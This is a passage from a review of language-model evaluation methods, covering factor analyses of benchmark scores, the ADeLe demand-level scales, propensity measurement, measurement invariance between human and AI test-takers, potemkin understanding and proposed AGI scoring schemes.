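3. Predict the scores of the top 20%.

This test is demanding because it requires predictions for models better than any in the training group. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The next-best method, with an error of 1.47, used principal components, as did *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Principal components summarise all the variation in the scores, including variation specific to a single test, while factor analysis is meant to isolate the variation that the tests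 share.

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between the two averages came from one task, working out when somebody was free. Both methods clearly beat size alone, but it is still uncertain whether separating out measurement error improves predictions.

### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

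In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether economic benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests don't. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting). The four economic benchmarks were a test of work in a computer terminal, two tests of using tools to help customers (one of them in banking), and GDPval. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so the main analyses used those.

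Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The first, that one factor would dominate, held easily. Both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis kept a single factor. One factor on its own accounts for all of the common variation by definition, so Zhu extracted three to calculate a meaningful share. The first accounted for 74.5%, but this figure depends heavily on the method. It rose to 91.8% when Zhu converted the bounded scores to log odds, although a similar conversion had split up Kearns's dominant factor.

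Release date also accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (*R*² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction failed. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate, since the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

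The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Even after the date adjustment, parallel analysis kept one factor for all 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded highest on the same factor, but so did a test of broad factual knowledge and a harder terminal test that Zhu had classed as scientific coding. That factor may reflect working through many steps more than economic value.

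To test the last hypothesis, which was about prediction, Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. Zhu fitted the factors and the prediction rule on four-fifths of the models and tested the predictions on the remaining fifth. The table shows how much three factors reduced the squared error, on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1.

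| Held-out benchmark | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal work | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| Other customer service | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

These results use ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. A second linear method gave a similar gain. But with two tree learners, which predict through a series of yes/no splits, three factors did worse than the average, increasing the error by 0.23 and 0.18.

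The linear results deserve more weight. The tree learners predicted less accurately even from the average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. Still, the reversal means the gain depends on how one uses the factors. The gain also extends beyond paid work. With ridge regression, three factors improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048 across all eight.

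Some of the improvement could come from benchmarks that closely resemble each other. When Zhu held out one terminal test, for example, the other was still among the 11 predictors. Holding out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but Zhu didn't run it.

The two kinds of test can give different results because they use different criteria. Parallel analysis required a second factor to account for as much variation as 1.57 average tests, and it accounted for only 0.91. That is too little to distinguish it from noise in a sample this small, but even a minor dimension can make predictions slightly more accurate.

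Zhu recommends that designers of new benchmarks run both tests. A benchmark would have a good claim to measure something distinct if it forms its own factor and if several factors predict its scores better than an average does. However, the prediction test could be unfair to a benchmark that measures an ability no existing test involves, because no combination of existing tests would predict its scores well. Its designers would need to compare it with results outside the leaderboard.

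### A general ability or a general trend?

These studies can be read as showing that language models have a general ability that accounts for most of their benchmark performance. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Language models all start by learning to predict internet text, and the paper hypothesises that this shared objective dominates their performance across benchmarks. If it does, a single ability would be enough to describe them.

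The other reading is that we can learn little about what is inside any one model from a correlation across models. Children's height and vocabulary, for example, increase together but are not the same thing. AI developers improve many things at once, and Zhu notes that strong positive correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together. Burnell and colleagues mention another explanation from research on people, that complex tasks need several abilities in combination. Two tests can then correlate because both need the same ability, such as reading.

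The first reading works well for predicting the scores of typical models, as the 77% shows. It is much weaker as an explanation of how models work, because none of these studies changed one ability and measured the effect on the others. The difference matters most for a model with unusual training, such as one built for hacking. If the correlations exist because developers improve all abilities together, they may not hold when a developer improves only one.

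If separate skills merely improve together, most of the correlation between them should disappear among models of similar size, age and training budget. Kearns and Zhu each adjusted for only one shared cause, and a good deal of correlation remained in both studies. This favours a general ability, but data quality or a developer's skill could account for some of the remaining correlation.

Experiments on copies of the same model would be better evidence. Researchers could train one copy further on maths alone and then run the full set of tests on it. If a general ability causes the correlation across models, scores on the other tests should rise too, especially on those with the highest general loadings. If only maths improves, the correlation must have another source.

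Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but at −0.50 with language modelling. This hints at separate abilities, because a change that raises one ability and lowers another is hard to explain with a single general ability. But the study compared 29 different models, and the tuned ones may have differed in other ways. Instruction tuning also deliberately moves a model away from simply predicting text, so a loss in language modelling doesn't show that reasoning and comprehension are separate.

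Researchers could also disable parts of a model, an approach Kearns suggests for future work. If disabling one part impaired the model's arithmetic but not its knowledge of history, and disabling another did the opposite, the two abilities would depend on at least partly separate mechanisms, even if they correlate strongly across models. Damage that lowered every score would be harder to interpret, because it might have impaired a general ability or only stopped the model from understanding the questions. Researchers would need to check separately that the model could still understand them.

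## Can theory fix the dimensions in advance?

Factor analysis has found between one and eight abilities, depending on the models, the tests and the rule for when to stop. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by choosing the abilities first and then rating how much of each one every item requires (its *demand level*). Burden and colleagues did something similar for agents in a simulated arena, but they needed experts to draw a new layout for each kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for text tasks in general. Its test collection, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 items rated on 18 scales. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, and a supplement (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) adds many further checks.

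### Where the 18 scales come from

Zhou and colleagues started from an existing list of 14 capabilities based on research into human intelligence, animal cognition and AI. They kept the seven that apply to text and split three of them, for instance separating logical from quantitative reasoning, which gave 11. They then added five kinds of knowledge and two scales for factors that make an item harder without requiring more skill.

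| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Everyday life, natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences (such as mathematics), social sciences and humanities |
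| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality, volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared already on the internet, in a textbook or in another test, since a model may have memorised a common question. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. If an item consists of ten easy sums and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only 60% of the time. A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, accounts for lucky guesses and is 75% for a question with four options.

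Zhou and colleagues drew 11 of their 18 scales from theories of cognition and chose the rest using their own judgement. Even deciding how to split the dimensions took several rounds of discussion, and they expect others to extend the list.

Each scale runs from 0 (the item doesn't require that ability or knowledge) to 5+, and a rubric describes each level with three examples. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. A classic test of social understanding asks where Sally will look for a marble she put in a basket, after Anne moved it while she was away. This item might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for each level to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as the level below.

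### A language model as the rater

The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from AI conferences in 2024. GPT-4o rated every item on every scale, a total of 289,944 ratings. Using human raters would have been impractical, since a person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale.

Five of the researchers checked the ratings on 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They measured agreement using the index *r*<sub>WG</sub>, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ones. Their agreement averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, which on a six-level scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels. They then reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

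This index tends to be high when most items belong at the same level because, unlike Cohen's kappa, it doesn't correct for that. On the spatial scale, both the researchers and GPT-4o gave a zero to 29 of the 50 items, and raters can easily agree that a question about tax law needs no spatial reasoning. GPT-4o also got some individual ratings badly wrong. It put the question "What are the results of fertilization?" at level 4 for applied sciences, while the consensus was 0.

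GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its blind spots could have affected both its ratings and its answers. To address this, the supplement reports that GPT-4o's disagreements with the human ratings had almost no correlation with its wrong answers (−0.06 on average), and that using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead gave similar predictions. However, Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12% of the items because two automated graders could not agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. Removing its most ambiguous answers may help explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models.

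### From ratings to an ability

To estimate an ability, an evaluator needs to know how often a model succeeds at each demand level. Few items depend on only one ability, so Zhou and colleagues keep an item for a given scale only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale. For example, if an item needs level 2 for identifying relevant information but level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, they leave it out of the first scale, because a failure would probably be due to missing knowledge. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

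Their main example is Llama-3.1-405B on the natural-science scale, for which 3,785 items qualified. The model got 62% of them right, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. Suppose somebody repeats each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times. The test then contains almost 350,000 hard questions and only about 3,000 easier ones, and the model's accuracy falls below 40%. But its success rate at every level is the same as before, so the curve doesn't move and the ability stays at 4.3.

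In the resulting profiles, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is tentative because it comes from only about 300 items. In the two model families of known size, the largest model scored little better than the second-largest on nearly all scales.

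Researchers can also use the ratings to shorten the test before any model has taken it. Zhou and colleagues compared each item's ratings with those of its ten nearest neighbours, treated items in crowded regions as redundant, and removed 90% of those at random. The remaining 6,179 items gave nearly the same profiles. Adaptive tests can use even fewer questions, but they rely on difficulties estimated from other models' answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend the short version for work in progress and the full set for final results.

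### How absolute is the scale?

Like a measurement layout, ADeLe needs only a model's own answers to estimate its abilities, so testing new models doesn't change the old estimates. An evaluator can compare a new model with one from 2024 without refitting anything, which is useful because the set of available models changes every few months.

The scale depends on the rater, though. Suppose a new rating model gave every item half a level more than GPT-4o did. Every model's ability scores would rise by about half a level, although no model had improved. The similar predictions from DeepSeek-V3's ratings don't rule out such a shift, because a predictor trained on higher ratings would adjust for them. To keep scores comparable, evaluators would have to keep using the same rater, or have both raters rate a common set of items and adjust for the difference.

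Zhou and colleagues also argue that their scales are ratio scales, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, which is much harder to defend. Raters choose between six written descriptions, which mainly puts the items in order. In the fitted curve, each additional level lowers the log odds of success by the same amount, as on an interval scale. By the tenfold rule, level 4 is a hundred times harder than level 2, not twice as hard. The zero is meaningful, because an item can require no spatial reasoning at all, but that isn't enough to make the ratios meaningful.

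### What benchmarks require

The ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks had a wide range of levels on the intended scale and low levels on the others. Many failed at least one of these checks. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning but also demands a lot on almost every other scale. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between models that are all well above that range or all well below it.

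The supplement applies the same method to 12 benchmarks that researchers have cited in arguments about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored close to 100% on GSM8K's school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half, which mostly needs level 3 reasoning, and 13.3% on the hard half, which mostly needs level 4. Either side could have used these scores as evidence, but the levels give a more informative answer than yes or no, because they show that the model can reason at level 3 and usually fails at level 4.

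A harder test doesn't always require more reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, found that models did worse when they had to write out proofs, and attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the proof version requires only slightly more reasoning but much more verbal expression. It was also marked using a different method.

The audit is less conclusive about benchmarks that seem to test too many things. Across the whole collection, ratings for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. A hard logic puzzle will also get high ratings for critical thinking, so a benchmark may look impure because the scales overlap. The ratings also describe what an item seems to require, but a model may solve it another way.

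### Predicting success on new items

Good scales should help predict which items a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to predict success from an item's 19 ratings. They compared it with two methods that use the text of the question: a small fine-tuned language model and a classifier that averages numerical representations of the words.

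They also tried simpler or older ways of describing items. One was Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Another was Miller and Tang's six categories of work that people give to language models, such as summarising. A third was to ask GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

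| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word averages | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4o's difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
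| Bloom's taxonomy and difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's categories and difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 ratings did no better than the fine-tuned language model. But once the items had ratings, training took four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the text-based methods had learned patterns that no longer applied. Success rates predicted from the ratings were also closer to the actual rates on these benchmarks, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

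ADeLe looks less impressive when compared with rival descriptions. Its lead over the best rival was 0.074 on familiar tasks but only 0.036 on new benchmarks, where general scales should help most. Asking GPT-4o a single question about difficulty worked nearly as well. But a difficulty rating doesn't explain why an item is hard, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to know what to improve.

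Six ratings also predicted almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks. But different ratings mattered for different models, so evaluators shouldn't discard the others on this basis. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for the Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A list based on theory is less likely to leave out something that matters only for the next generation of models. Still, these results show that the 18 scales are a useful way to describe test items, not that AI systems have 18 separate abilities.

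### Is it really 88% accurate?

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUCs of 0.882 and 0.870, both for familiar tasks. The AUCs were 0.852 and 0.843 on new tasks, and 0.826 and 0.818 on new benchmarks.

AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so predicting success every time would be 71% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5. The supplement shows how many of GPT-4o's items fell into each band of predicted probability. If those probabilities are as accurate as the paper reports, choosing the likelier outcome for each item would be right about 83% of the time. The 88% therefore looks like an AUC for familiar tasks that somebody has described as accuracy on new ones.

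The random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's past results. It doesn't use the model's ability profile, though Microsoft also describes the predictions as a comparison between that profile and a task's demands. In the supplement, the best formula for comparing profiles with demands had an average AUC of 0.757 (0.826 for GPT-4o). The profiles contain useful information, but the headline result supports the ratings more than the profiles.

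### Uneven profiles and combined demands

When a model is much better at some things than others, estimating one ability at a time can make the result depend on which items are in the collection. Suppose a model has excellent scientific knowledge but poor logic, and half of the level-4 science items also need level-4 logic. The method allows such items because their logic demand is no higher than their science demand. The model might get all the purely factual items right and all the others wrong. Its success rate at level 4 would then be 50%, so its science ability would be estimated at about 4. With a collection of only factual items, the same model's estimated science ability would be much higher.

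The earlier claim that the ability doesn't change with the mix of items therefore holds for the mix of levels on that scale, but not for the mix of other demands. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands occur together in the collection. A measurement layout or a multidimensional item response model would estimate the abilities jointly and could attribute the failures to logic, but it would need stronger assumptions about how abilities combine.

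Combining the separate abilities into a prediction is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item with corresponding demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. Applying the standard S-curve to each difference gives chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, which we can combine in several ways.

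| Rule | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 67% |
| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Product | 7% |

Only the product clearly predicts failure. The supplement tested only averages, and the best one, which was between the first two rules in the table, would give about a 57% chance of success here. With 18 demands, one serious weakness would affect an average even less. Multiplying 18 chances would make the prediction too low, because overlapping scales would count the same difficulty several times. A random forest can learn from the data which weaknesses are enough to cause failure, but its predictions are much harder to explain.

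### Beyond level 5

The ratings stop at 5+, and the best models in the study still succeeded fairly often at that level. Their abilities on some scales were above 5, so Zhou and colleagues had to extend the curve beyond the data. Small differences in success rates can then change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of level-4 items and 70% of level-5 items. Extending the trend in log odds suggests it would succeed half the time at about level 6.6. With 75% success on level-5 items instead, that estimate would rise to about 8.8.

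Zhou and colleagues stabilize the fitted curve by assuming that every model would fail completely at level 20 and giving that assumed point substantial weight. This prevents absurd results, but the highest ability estimates then partly reflect the assumption. They also report the area under the curve instead of the level where it crosses 50%. The two are nearly equal for a strong model with a steep curve, but the area can be much larger for a weak model with a flat curve, so low abilities may be overstated.

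This affects most of today's leading models. The newest of the 15 models were o1 and the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, all from around the start of 2025. o1 already got 84% of the items right. Microsoft's article also reports gains for GPT-5, but current models are far stronger than GPT-5. The project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still describes the original 16,108 items.

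Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to items already rated 5+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same. Writing the new rubrics will be difficult because they define a level by how many people it takes to find one who can solve the item, and at level 10 that would be ten billion, more than the world's population. They would also need new rubrics for images, sound, robotics and navigation, since all the current items are text.

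### When more is not better

Having more of a capability never hurts, but that isn't true of a *propensity*, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as avoiding risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adapted the demand scales to measure propensities. Seven of the 14 researchers had also worked on ADeLe.

Suppose a model can have $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice by that standard. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. Success requires a level of caution within a certain band, so the item needs two limits instead of one difficulty:

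*P*(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *b*<sub>low</sub>)) × σ(*a*(*b*<sub>high</sub> − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, *a* sets how sharply success drops at the limits, and *A* adjusts the height of the curve. The first S-curve is low when the model has too little of the tendency and the second is low when it has too much, so together they form a hill. If an item has no upper limit, the second curve is always 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model for capabilities.

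Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits for the gambling item at −3 and 1, where positive numbers mean more caution. A model at −1, midway between them, should always choose correctly. With a basic slope of 1, the chance of a correct choice falls to about 54% at either limit, and to 17% for a model at 2.

These figures include a correction for narrow bands. Without it, even a model exactly in the middle of a band two units wide would have only a 53% chance of success. That makes no sense, because a narrow band should make success depend on having the right tendency, and a model that has it should succeed reliably. The correction therefore steepens the curve for narrow bands and sets *A* so that the curve always peaks at 1.

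GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each item, using rubrics that run from −3 to +3. The rubrics cover four tendencies: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Raters have to set a narrow band around zero for items that need an unbiased model, and no limits for items on which the tendency makes no difference.

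The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and measured how far they moved. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone. This is good evidence that the scales can detect deliberate changes, but weaker evidence that they can measure the subtler tendencies models pick up in ordinary training, especially since the researchers wrote easy questions designed to bring out the four tendencies.

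A test also needs items with different bands. If a model fails only the gambling item, we can't tell from the formula whether it was too cautious or too reckless, because the formula uses only success or failure. If the model also fails items that require boldness but passes items that require caution, it is more likely to be too cautious.

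## Can tests and scales made for humans measure AI?

There are decades of evidence about what scores on school exams and intelligence tests mean, but only for people. Developers give these tests to AI models anyway. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for instance, compared the model's results on university entrance exams with those of human candidates. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) likens this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean what it means for a person.

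Comparing people with models requires *measurement invariance*, which means that a score has the same meaning in both groups. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician Meredith published in 1993:

*F*(*X* | θ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | θ)

Here *X* is the set of answers, θ is the test-taker's level on the construct, *g* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of possible results. If we know a test-taker's level, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change the results we expect.

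Suppose a chemistry test has ten written questions and ten with diagrams. All 20 have a difficulty of 0 for students. For chatbots, the written ones have a difficulty of −1 and the diagrams a difficulty of 1. Under the Rasch model, a student and a chatbot with an ability of 0 would get these scores:

| | Written questions | Diagrams | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot | 73% | 27% | 50% |

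The student and the chatbot both score 50% overall. From that score, a teacher could infer that the student can probably answer half the diagram questions, but the same inference would be wrong for the chatbot. If the examiners drop the diagram questions, the chatbot leads by 73% to 50%, although neither one's abilities have changed.

Answers alone can't reveal every failure of invariance. If all 20 questions were one point easier for chatbots, the results would look exactly as if chatbots were one point more able. Analysts can only find questions that are unusually easy or hard for one group compared with the rest of the test. This limitation matters for studies like *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), which used 489 questions from a national assessment to place 11 models on the same ability scale as US pupils. A shared scale is meaningful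 only if the questions work the same way for both groups.

### Where students and chatbots differ

Exam designers routinely use differential item functioning to look for questions that are unfair to a group, such as a maths question whose wording trips up second-language speakers. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each took the same test 20 times.

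Students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%, but some questions produced very different results.

| Question | What it involves | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting diagrams of solutions | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | Noticing what the wording implies about gas volumes | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | Tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |

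Zeinfeld and colleagues used a regression to compare students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test, and flagged ten questions on which the two groups performed differently. To check for false alarms, they repeated the comparison 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. Three questions were falsely flagged at least eight times each, but only one of them was among the original ten. All three barely separated strong students from weak ones.

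Two chemistry experts studied the flagged questions. Chatbots tended to avoid common student misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. They did worse with diagrams, subtle wording and some long calculations.

The exact figures wouldn't apply to every chatbot. Twenty runs of one model are much more alike than 20 students, and half of the models were older ones that scored much lower. The newer models' training data may have included the questions. Matching test-takers by their scores on the rest of the test is also imperfect, because some of those questions favour one group too.

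A human-like score on a personality test can be meaningless. These tests often pair statements like "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" and score them in opposite directions. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agrees with every statement can seem to have a typical human personality. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately consistent but didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks.

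Sühr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. Their case against calling a result "intelligence" or "personality" is strong, but the answers can still be useful even if a test doesn't measure the same trait in AI as in humans. A chatbot that fails questions about diagrams probably has trouble with those diagrams, whatever its total score means.

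### Potemkin understanding

Even a long exam contains only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways.

A haiku in English usually has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people only ever misunderstand this in two ways, by thinking that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three short lines will do. An examiner can test them by asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. Anyone with either misunderstanding will say yes, so a person who says no must understand the concept. But a model might count syllables correctly in poems about frogs and wrongly in poems about trains, so if the examiner's poem is about a frog, the model will pass without understanding haikus.

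To state this formally, Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* as a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition of a concept as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* for which

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

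A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages, if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, *f*\*. Keystones are valid for models if models can interpret a concept only in the ways people do. That condition is stricter than necessary, because models could make mistakes that people don't, as long as answering the questions in *S* would reveal them. But nobody has shown that ordinary exams would reveal such mistakes.

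The researchers used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology to test whether models actually have potemkin understanding. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
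| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

In another experiment, models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, with rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. These rates are half the reported scores of 0.22, 0.64 and 0.03.

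A third experiment used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them and graded their own answers. Their grades were inconsistent about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this to 0.62 and call it a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because models may also approve their own mistakes. However, the models also had to write slightly wrong answers to grade, so some inconsistencies may only mean that a model failed to write a wrong answer.

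A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap, because if people who can define a haiku also misjudge a quarter of the examples, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The reply still describes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. It also halves all the rates to undo the paper's doubling, although the paper had not doubled those for writing and editing.

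Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that required several correct uses as well as a definition, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time, even if its mistakes were random slips. The formal definition has the same weakness, because a single slip makes *f* differ from *f*\*.

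*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) studied a related problem by comparing the rules that people and models gave for ConceptARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Among the rules that worked, about 5% of people's and 19% of models' were not the ones the designers intended. Models' unintended rules also referred to objects much less often than their intended ones, while people's did not. People take shortcuts too, but apparently fewer and of a different kind, which supports the premise of the potemkin argument. The models tested were released by 2025, and current models may give unintended rules much less often.

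### A percentage of a well-educated adult

The most ambitious human-based schemes are meant to cover all of cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its total score gives 10% weight to each of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores.

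| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scheme shows weaknesses that a set of academic benchmarks would miss. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge but zero for storing new memories. Wide knowledge is good evidence that a person can learn and remember, but not that a language model can, because a model can acquire its knowledge in training and then retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

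GPT-5's total of 57% is harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 was better than 57% of people or was 57% of the way to AGI. The total gives speed the same weight as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a score of 90% could still be severely impaired by amnesia, and recommend reporting the profile with the total.

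*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise severe weaknesses. Averaging the square roots of the ten scores and then squaring the result would lower GPT-5's total to about 49%, and a geometric mean would lower it to zero.

The scheme specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available, but two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a standard procedure makes human tests reproducible without making them valid or invariant for AI. A theory of how people's abilities vary may also not fit AI systems, as Ilić and Gignac found with their four-ability model.

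### Percentiles and expert levels

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would give secret, independently checked tasks under the same conditions to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system outperforms.

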